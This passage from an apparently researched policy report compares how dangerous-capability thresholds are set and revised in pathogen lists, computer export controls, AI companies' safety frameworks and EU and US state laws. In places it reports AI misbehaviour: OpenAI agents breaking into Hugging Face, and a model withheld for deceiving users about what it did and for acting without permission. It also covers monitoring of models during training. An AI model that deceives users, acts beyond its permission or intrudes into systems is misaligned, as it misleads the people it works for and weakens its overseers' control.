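The two-year review can take much longer than two years. In March 2020, officials asked for comments on removing *Brucella* from the list, and 325 of the 335 responses supported removing at least one species. The expert committee last met to discuss the comments that December. The departments didn't formally propose the change until January 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, almost five years after the first request for comments. APHIS says that it started the review within two years of finishing the previous one, but the law requires the departments to both review and republish the list every two years.

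The long process did give critics a chance to influence the outcome. CDC had proposed removing the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from Tier 1, the part of the list with extra security requirements. It kept them there after the consultation, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

CDC can add an agent more quickly than it can remove one. In November 2021, it used an interim rule to add viruses made by putting the original SARS virus's virulence genes into the virus that causes COVID-19. It confirmed the change in a final rule after considering public comments. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the ordinary COVID-19 virus is not on the list, so here a particular modification puts a virus in the category. Adding agents faster than removing them makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than a needless restriction,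 although the delay with *Brucella* burdened researchers.

A list of named pathogens works less well for pathogens nobody has named. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) describes concerns that scientists could synthesise a pathogen from its genetic sequence instead of obtaining a sample, modify a listed one until the name no longer clearly applied, or create an entirely new one. It concluded that the select agent programme "necessarily focuses on the known" and works best for tracking existing stocks between registered laboratories. Companies that make DNA to order face the same difficulty, and *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* notes that even the most qualified struggle to tell whether an order matches a controlled pathogen.

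*Catching bugs*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the select agent programme as a possible model for AI regulation. It argues that the two fields share several problems to some extent: the risks are hard to forecast, some arise during research, and the technology changes quickly.

The programme's scheduled reviews would be useful for AI, but a list of named models would quickly go out of date. Developers release new models every few months, and anyone can make new versions of models with public weights. If open models are about four months behind the frontier, a review every two years would miss most of the period in which restrictions on a leading model make a difference.

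Stocks of AI models would also be harder to track than stocks of pathogens. A thief can copy a model's weights perfectly at almost no cost and publish them worldwide, whereas growing more of a stolen pathogen takes suitable equipment and skill.

### Computer limits that kept rising

In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of powerful computers, which have both military and commercial uses. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted buyers' countries into tiers, each with its own limit. Computers below a tier's limit could be exported to countries in that tier without an individual licence.

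Tier 3 had tighter limits than Tiers 1 and 2, and it initially had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Until August 1999, these were 7,000 and 2,000 MTOPS. A rule in the Federal Register (1999) then began a rapid series of increases:

| Date of rule | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) | How long the civilian limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 1999** | 12,300 | 2,000, later 6,500 | 7 months |
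| **March 2000** | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August | 7 months |
| **October 2000** | 28,000 | 28,000 | 3 months |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 | 85,000 | Less than 3 years |

The civilian limit rose twelvefold in under 18 months. The president announced the changes, and the Commerce Department wrote the rules. Progress in the computer industry prompted the revisions, which had no fixed review date. Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the March rule, cites continuing technological advances. The October rule, in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), states that computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS were so widely available that this was now a "realistic and enforceable control level".

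The separate military limit depended on context. In late 1999, a seller could export a 10,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian company in a Tier 3 country without a licence, but not to the country's army. The October 2000 rule abolished this distinction, which would have been hard to maintain anyway because a seller can check who is buying a computer but has little control over who uses it later. An AI company that hosts its own model has more control because it can keep monitoring a customer and withdraw access.

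Officials sometimes could not keep up with the market. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain performance level to Tier 3 countries, and Congress required a 180-day wait before that level could change. The notification level rose to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) had already raised the licensing limit from 28,000 to 85,000. The old licensing limit had lasted about half as long as the 180-day wait.

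In December 2003, the government raised the threshold for most controls from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). This implemented a change that an international group of exporting countries had made a year earlier.

### When the measure itself wears out

Raising the export limits could not fix the problem of measuring each computer's performance separately. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains that a high-performance computer could be a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. A buyer who couldn't get a machine above the limit might therefore connect several below it.

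In April 2006, the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the old measure, MTOPS, with "adjusted peak performance". Officials had found MTOPS difficult to calculate and, after major changes in computer design, poor at ranking machines. They also had to set new thresholds for the new measure. The old figure of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 units on the new scale in several rules but 0.1 in another. An AI developer that replaces an outdated test must similarly decide what score on the new test counts as dangerous.

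The computers' availability was a good reason to stop enforcing an old limit, but it didn't show that they had become less useful to a weapons programme. Because the limit also determined who needed a licence, officials could not easily relax the restriction without changing the limit, whereas an AI developer can relax a model's safeguards without changing its category.

The computer limits are most like thresholds based on training compute, which will also include more and more models as hardware improves. But each additional computer had to be built and shipped, which gave export officials another chance to stop it. AI companies have no such chance to stop additional copies of a model once its weights are public.

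## How have developers revised their thresholds, and were the revisions justified?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all revised their safety frameworks since 2023, sometimes within days of finding that a model was close to a threshold. An AI company can replace its framework overnight, whereas US officials who wanted to raise an export limit on computers had to publish a new rule, and for one kind of limit Congress made them wait 180 days.

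A revision can change a threshold, the safeguards required for models above it, or the company's commitment to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. The same revision can make some of these stricter and others looser. For example, a company could lower a threshold so that it covers more models, but also drop its commitment to pause. Someone who compared only the thresholds would think the policy had become stricter.

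### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Fortune reports that OpenAI had said it would not release any model above medium risk. Version 2 dropped the lower two levels because, OpenAI explained, they had played no practical part in its safety work. Little was lost, since "below High" sets the same limit for release as "medium" did. But outsiders can no longer tell from the rating whether a model falls just short of High or is nowhere near it.

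The rule for releasing a model changed more. Under the old approach, staff repeated the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI called this "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works. A good reason for the change is that a model that refuses every question in a test may still answer someone who words the question differently, so a low score with safeguards on is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker. But the old rule produced a score that outsiders could compare with a published limit, whereas company leaders now judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

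OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which it said did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz points to the old definition of Critical persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model seems clearly capable of severe harm. OpenAI could reasonably have said that no model was close to that level, but that would be a reason to rate models low on persuasion while keeping the category.

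OpenAI has since recognised persuasion as a danger again, in another document, but has published no threshold for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers. It calls its approach exploratory and gives no levels for manipulation, although it gives three for cyberattacks.

OpenAI said it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category because much of the relevant expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and because a weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It did not claim that the harm would be too small. This explanation is more convincing than the one for persuasion, but it still leaves a potentially catastrophic ability without a threshold because the company can't measure it. That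 is a reason to ask a government to measure it.

Finally, OpenAI split up its old category for model autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked danger but moved two other parts to the research list because it thought their threat models were not yet mature. These were a model's ability to survive and copy itself, and "long-range autonomy", which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. Fifteen months after this change, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in much this way.

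OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a report on safeguards against misaligned models whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only area where crossing a threshold triggered such safeguards. It also raised concerns about the cyber thresholds themselves. In hindsight, the commentary was right to focus on cybersecurity.

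The timing of the revision gives little reason for suspicion. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that this would soon change. Three months later it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology under the new text, so the revision did not keep its next important model out of that category.

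OpenAI consulted external experts and borrowed ideas from other companies, including Meta's criteria for choosing dangers and Anthropic's practice of writing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, but no outsider had a vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to Fortune, outside experts were divided about the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

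### A Critical model arrives before the new rules

The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", but it contained no such standard, and its appendix gave examples of safeguards for High models only. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the unsettled response to Critical models among the document's weaknesses.

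OpenAI had not updated the framework by the time it rated Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, and 11 days later it announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching Critical levels, which had been hypothetical when the framework was written. On 1 September, more than 16 months after version 2, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old text. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework, so it broke no promise, but it had foreseen the problem and had plenty of time to deal with it.

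It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also stopped many other uses of Astra until they met new security requirements, but let some training and testing continue under stricter controls. OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical only on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient, so Astra never had a Critical rating while OpenAI admitted to lacking adequate safeguards.

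That sequence is consistent with the wording, but it shows how a company can avoid a halt by delaying a rating. OpenAI had a real reason for the delay, since it spent those weeks collecting better evidence about what Astra could do. It was also more cautious than it would have been with a model it simply considered High.

The standard for safeguards is a more serious problem. When OpenAI announced the rating, it said that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected critical systems with the model, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI published them in the same announcement in which it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A standard can't constrain a verdict published at the same time, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose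 the standard first.

OpenAI tightened other rules without waiting for the rewrite. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The framework explicitly required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Sol is rated High, so the new rules extend protection to less dangerous models.

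In effect, OpenAI created a new threshold in a blog post and named it after a model, Sol. Employees who use Sol every day may find the threshold easy to apply, but outsiders would find it harder because OpenAI has not said which abilities count. For example, it is unclear whether a future model that was worse than Sol at most work but better at hacking would need monitoring.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026. In August it gave only general aims: to connect safeguards across training and release, reflect the settings in which models operate, and involve outside organisations. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new safety documentation for training runs. Its 18 November account of risk management describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the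 public. So far the company has mostly changed safeguards and procedures, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new thresholds will be higher or lower.

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates why a rewrite could be justified. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company withheld the model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to tell users honestly what it had done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without permission. OpenAI's High and Critical categories describe dangerous abilities, so they don't cover either of these problems.

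Staffing may affect how well OpenAI applies its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has published more versions of its policy than OpenAI has, and keeps a dated public record of them. The table lists the main change in each version after the first, which took effect in September 2023.

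| Version | Main change | What it affected | Stricter or looser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.0, October 2024** | Up to six months between rounds of tests, instead of three | Testing | Looser |
| **2.1, March 2025** | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two | Thresholds | Stricter |
| **2.2, May 2025** | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Safeguards | Looser |
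| **3.0, February 2026** | Risk reports and safety roadmaps in place of most preset safeguards; pledge to pause dropped | Safeguards and commitment | Looser, with wider reporting |
| **3.1, April 2026** | Clearer definition of a doubling in AI progress | Threshold | Depends on how one read 3.0 |
| **3.2, April 2026** | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Oversight | Stricter |
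| **3.3, May 2026** | New wording for the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Unclear |
| **3.4, July 2026** | New wording for the threshold on automated research | Threshold | Unclear |

The 2024 revision followed a review in which Anthropic disclosed several shortcomings in its testing. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving their methods for drawing out what the models could do. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts. Tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin its policy called for to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had added more than minimal risk.

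Anthropic then doubled the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The reason is plausible, since a careless test may be worse than a late one. But missing a deadline by three days is weak evidence that the interval should be three months longer, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. A grace period of two weeks would have solved the problem Anthropic described.

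Anthropic's March 2025 changes made its policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also distinguished models that can fully automate entry-level AI research from models that can dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. These additions specified in advance when models would need more than ASL-3 protection, which is how the original policy was supposed to develop.

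Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic no longer had to claim, for example, that its security could stop a skilled employee who decided to steal the model's weights.

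Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been right that few companies could stop such a person, and ASL-3 was aimed mainly at attackers with fewer resources. But the timing is hard to defend. Anthropic had long known that it would need to meet the standard, so it could have proposed the narrower wording months earlier. Making the change a week before the standard first applied gave outsiders reason to suspect that Anthropic had adjusted the requirement to fit its existing security.

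The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, also came two weeks after Anthropic had concluded, with difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research. The rewrite replaced the scheme that included this threshold, so a critic could say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as a model reached it.

That criticism is only partly fair. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to writing such a report, on the risk of sabotage, for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 alongside its verdict. Version 3.0 then kept the substance of this requirement by extending risk reports to all the models Anthropic deploys.

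It was reasonable for Anthropic to replace a threshold that staff could no longer apply confidently, and to require reports on more models. But Anthropic also greatly narrowed its promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. That change should be judged separately, because the other two didn't require it.

Anthropic wrote later versions of its policy partly in response to readers. Version 3.0 had described AI doubling the rate of progress, and some readers could not tell whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities and said that this did not significantly change the policy. However, that threshold is the harder one to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers might become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. Anthropic also stated in version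 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it could already do.

Version 3.2 gave outsiders a larger role. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an external review of a risk report, and it can approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These reviewers examine Anthropic's conclusions about its models, but Anthropic's notes on the revisions do not mention any outside review of the policy changes before they took effect.

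It is unclear whether the last two revisions raised or lowered the thresholds, because both changed how the threshold was described instead of simply making it higher or lower. Anthropic said that the new weapons wording fits the threat better and that the old wording for automated research had been hard to apply. Both are good reasons to rewrite a threshold. Determining whether either revision also loosened the policy would require judging the same models under the old and new wording.

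### Additions at Google and Meta

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added dangers to track. In September 2025, the company introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added its lower tier for significant but not severe harm, which can flag a model before it reaches a main threshold. The two companies moved in opposite directions on manipulation despite having access to much the same research, which suggests that the evidence did not require either decision.

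Adding a category places little burden on a company if no model is near it, so additions alone don't prove that a policy has become stricter. Strictness also depends on what happens when a model reaches a category. Google still decides internally whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which drew criticism in outside commentary on version 3.1 of its framework. Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" is more significant because it makes the main test easier for a model to meet.

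### The case for letting companies revise

Anyone who wrote a threshold in 2023 was guessing about models that didn't exist and tests that nobody had tried, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. If a company can't correct them, it has to follow a rule that no longer makes sense or quietly reinterpret it, and an open revision is better than either. Anthropic's missed deadline is a small example. The company could have complied with its policy by running worse tests on time, but it would have learned less about its models.

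Anthropic applies the same reasoning to larger matters in defending its 2026 rewrite. It says that its preset levels and lists of required controls had not worked as it hoped, and that it had come to doubt that stopping alone would make the world safer. Williams and Freund partly agree, since they prefer an openly conditional promise to a pledge with an escape clause.

Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, which supports the defence in one respect. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it described as independent of any security incident. Neither company had an unconditional duty to wait, so giving up a promise to pause evidently did not remove the willingness to pause.

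### The case against

A commitment is useful because it binds a company when the company would prefer not to be bound. If the company can rewrite the commitment at that point, the original text was only a prediction of what the company would want to do. This objection to revising thresholds applies even when a company acts in good faith, because people about to launch an important product may sincerely find the arguments for a looser rule more convincing than they would have a year earlier.

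Critics can point out that Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard first applied, and dropped its pledge to pause two weeks after it had trouble ruling out a dangerous ability. The argument that Anthropic was learning also justifies changing the tests better than it justifies dropping the pledge. Anthropic discovered by experience that its tests were ambiguous, but it had known about competition from the start, as the emergency exception in its 2023 policy shows.

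The voluntary pauses of 2026 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody outside the companies could have predicted them, so rivals could not rely on them. According to InfoCom, OpenAI cites its own pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. If those companies had made dependable public commitments, OpenAI would have known at least part of the answer.

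Companies can also weaken a commitment without revising any document, as OpenAI may have done in 2026. That September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. They receive some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. He was also troubled that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment it had made at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the agreements are a first step towards full access.

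On balance, the case for a revision is strong when a company replaces a poor test or an outdated list of safeguards, especially if it explains the change before a model is affected. The case is weak when the company relaxes its planned response to a danger it still believes in. Companies usually make that kind of change because of their own costs or their rivals' behaviour, and rarely because they understand the danger better.

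### Rules for changing the rules

A notice period would address the problem of timing. For example, a company could be required to announce any looser threshold or safeguard 60 days before it took effect, but be free to tighten a rule immediately. The US government handles its list of dangerous pathogens similarly, adding entries quickly and removing them more slowly. Under a 60-day rule, Anthropic's narrower definition of insiders could not have applied to Opus 4 at launch. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release, or admit publicly that it had not met it.

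A two-month wait that applied only to looser rules would not have delayed the new powers for Anthropic's Trust. This addresses the objection that AI changes too quickly for such a wait, given that Anthropic published five versions of its policy in the 134 days between late February and early July 2026. The company would sometimes have to argue about whether a rewording loosened a rule, and it would be safest to give notice whenever it was unsure.

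Companies could also keep the old threshold in force for any model already in training when they announce a change. OpenAI did something like this when it rated Astra under the existing definition of Critical while planning a new framework, so nobody can accuse it of rewriting the definition to get a lower rating. The rule would be harmful if the old threshold had a serious gap, as OpenAI's did for safeguards at the Critical level. The rule should therefore preserve only the old protections that are stricter than the new ones.

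OpenAI's legal framework could make it harder to change a threshold without readers noticing. Its highest cyber tier repeats the wording of the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost exactly, so if OpenAI rewrote only one document, readers could compare how a model is classified under each. The two documents already differ on how much harm counts as severe. The legal framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

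When a company changes a threshold, it could report each model's result under both the old and the new version. The developer in the hospital example set its threshold at an increase of half a percentage point in attackers' success rate. Suppose it raises the threshold to one point and its next model adds 0.8 points. If the developer reports the result only under the new threshold, the model appears safely below it. Reporting both results would show that the model is below the threshold only because the developer raised it, and the developer would have to explain why that change was right.

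Comparing each version only with the one before would let small changes add up unnoticed, as with the five models that each added one point. If the developer doubled its line three times, from 0.5 to 1, 2 and then 4 points, a model that added 1.5 points would be under the two newest lines but at three times the original. A company should therefore also keep reporting against its first version. It can stop once models get nearly every question right on the old tests, because the results would then do little to distinguish between models.

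None of this establishes whether the new threshold is a good one, so outside review would help. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, contains terms that could be adapted. As quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The assessors are examining models and safeguards, but a reviewer working on the same terms could examine a draft framework, see the test results of models close to the threshold, and publish an opinion before the change took effect.

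Companies could also agree in advance on what would justify a change. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared capability limits for AI systems, which a model could cross only after its safeguards were proven adequate. InfoCom reports that the limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety methods grows and as human abilities develop. This is better than letting each company revise its limits for any reason it likes, but somebody still has to decide when confidence has grown enough, and OpenAI has not settled how the limits would be enforced.

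OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure that would also need careful handling. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal software, so nobody else can check them.

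A joint body may take over some of these decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it controlled the thresholds, no member could loosen its own a week before a launch. But the three companies could still agree to loosen them together, and all three would have the same commercial reason to do so.

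## How do laws define and update their categories of dangerous models?

A law could set all the thresholds itself, but the laws in the European Union and three US states mostly leave each company to define the danger categories it uses to manage catastrophic risk. These laws do determine which developers have to manage that risk.

### A European definition that moves

The EU's AI Act has a special class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *Article 3* of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and could do widespread damage, for example to public health or security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

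The EU definition ranks models against one another and doesn't name any specific dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe what a dangerous model could help someone do, such as make a known weapon.

*Article 51* also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *Recital 111*, which gives the lawmakers' reasoning, calls this an "initial threshold" and says the count should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

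Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model is an exception. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, put the burden of proof on the developer, who should submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

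A developer can't remove a model from the class by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risk, which the safeguards then reduce. In this respect, the EU classifies models much as Google does when it assesses "inherent risk".

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists the criteria. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and tools. But the Commission must also consider how many users it has, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model's popularity can therefore help put it in the class even if its capabilities haven't changed.

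### What happens to a frontier model from 2023?

The standard set by the definition rises whenever someone builds a more advanced model, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations until the Commission amends it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, in the systemic-risk class. GPT-4's training compute can't fall, so the presumption will apply to it as long as the threshold remains 10²⁵. Yet GPT-4 is now far behind the most advanced models, so it no longer fits the definition that the threshold is supposed to represent.

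The Commission's guidelines partly resolve this conflict by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, rather than treating "high-impact" as a fixed level. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. If OpenAI still offered GPT-4 and notified the Commission in 2027, it could argue that the model was four years out of date.

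A newer model could be harder to remove from the class. Suppose a company notifies the Commission about a leading model in 2026, when it has no grounds to contest the classification. By 2029 the model is outdated, but Article 52 provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model individually. If another company then trained an equally capable model with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations and persuaded the Commission that this model was far behind the frontier, the 2026 model would stay in the class even though the new one was excluded.

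The burden on the first company may be modest, since under the EU's code of practice developers are expected to match their effort to the risk and can reuse assessments that are still appropriate. The exemption for the second company is more worrying. If the 2026 model could help a novice make a weapon, so can the 2029 model, regardless of any better models released in between. The law therefore has the same moving baseline as the five-model example. The Commission could still designate the 2029 model, but only if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

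The best argument for the EU's definition is that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do, whereas people have had years to study older ones. That is a good reason to examine new models most closely, but not to assume that a model stops being dangerous once more capable ones exist.

### Companies set the tiers

The Act doesn't divide its systemic-risk class any further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, leaves further division to them. Each signatory writes a framework that sets out and justifies its own "systemic risk tiers" and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached.

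The Code covers models, not the products people build with them. But signatories' risk assessments should still account for the software, including scaffolds, that people can be expected to connect to a model, and for the computing power available when the model runs.

Signatories must consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI's legal framework includes manipulation although its Preparedness Framework has no category for it.

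The Code also makes it harder to change a framework quietly. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues had found that without such explanations, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments for good reason or weakened them. Developers must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risk from one of their models is unacceptable.

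Under the Code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of any update to its framework within five business days of confirming the update. The Office may therefore learn of a looser threshold only after the company has adopted it. But the Code requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Anthropic published its narrower security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have been too late if the two-week deadline also applied to updates.

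### Relying on a similar model

Signatories normally have to let independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. It has to show, among other things, that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. It can also skip the step if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers of "similarly safe or safer" models don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports.

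This is sensible for a minor new version, because a full evaluation would take up scarce experts' time and probably reveal little. But small differences could add up, as they did in the five-model example, unless developers compare every later model with one that outsiders have fully evaluated.

Benchmarks are also a limited guide to how similar two models are, because models that score equally with one scaffold may score very differently with another, as the ARC-AGI-3 results for a single model suggest.

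### Three US states with one definition

California's SB 53, already in force, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The EU lets developers argue that a model above its threshold isn't among the most advanced, whereas California makes the threshold part of the definition of a frontier model.

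California's rules also depend on the developer. The National Law Review reports that anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one. The strictest rules apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

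The revenue test can lag behind a company's growth. A start-up whose revenue rose from $50 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain. But Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and the penalty could encourage companies to write vaguely. A statement that a company "may consider" pausing is much harder to violate than a promise to pause when a model scores above 50% on a test.

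New York and Illinois have followed California. Maldonado compares the laws in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only above a minimum computing cost of $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives also use California's definition.

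The table applies these definitions to some invented models.

| Model | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| **A leading model from 2023, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations** | Presumed to be in the class; the developer can contest this when it notifies | Not covered |
| **An efficient 2026 model that matches the best, trained with 5 × 10²⁵** | In the class | Not covered |
| **A distilled 2026 model that matches the best, trained with 5 × 10²⁴** | Fits the definition, but the developer need not notify | Not covered |
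| **A mediocre 2026 model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, from a company with $100 million in revenue** | Presumed to be in the class; contestable | Covered, with lighter duties |
| **The same mediocre model from a company with $5 billion in revenue** | Presumed to be in the class; contestable | Covered, with the full duties |

The states' laws would miss two models that match the best in the world and include one that doesn't. The EU does better because its class includes any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But under the Commission's guidelines, only compute can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other indicators, so it would have to find the distilled model itself.

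### Has anyone changed the numbers?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the training-compute threshold in Article 51. The Commission's online text of the article, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

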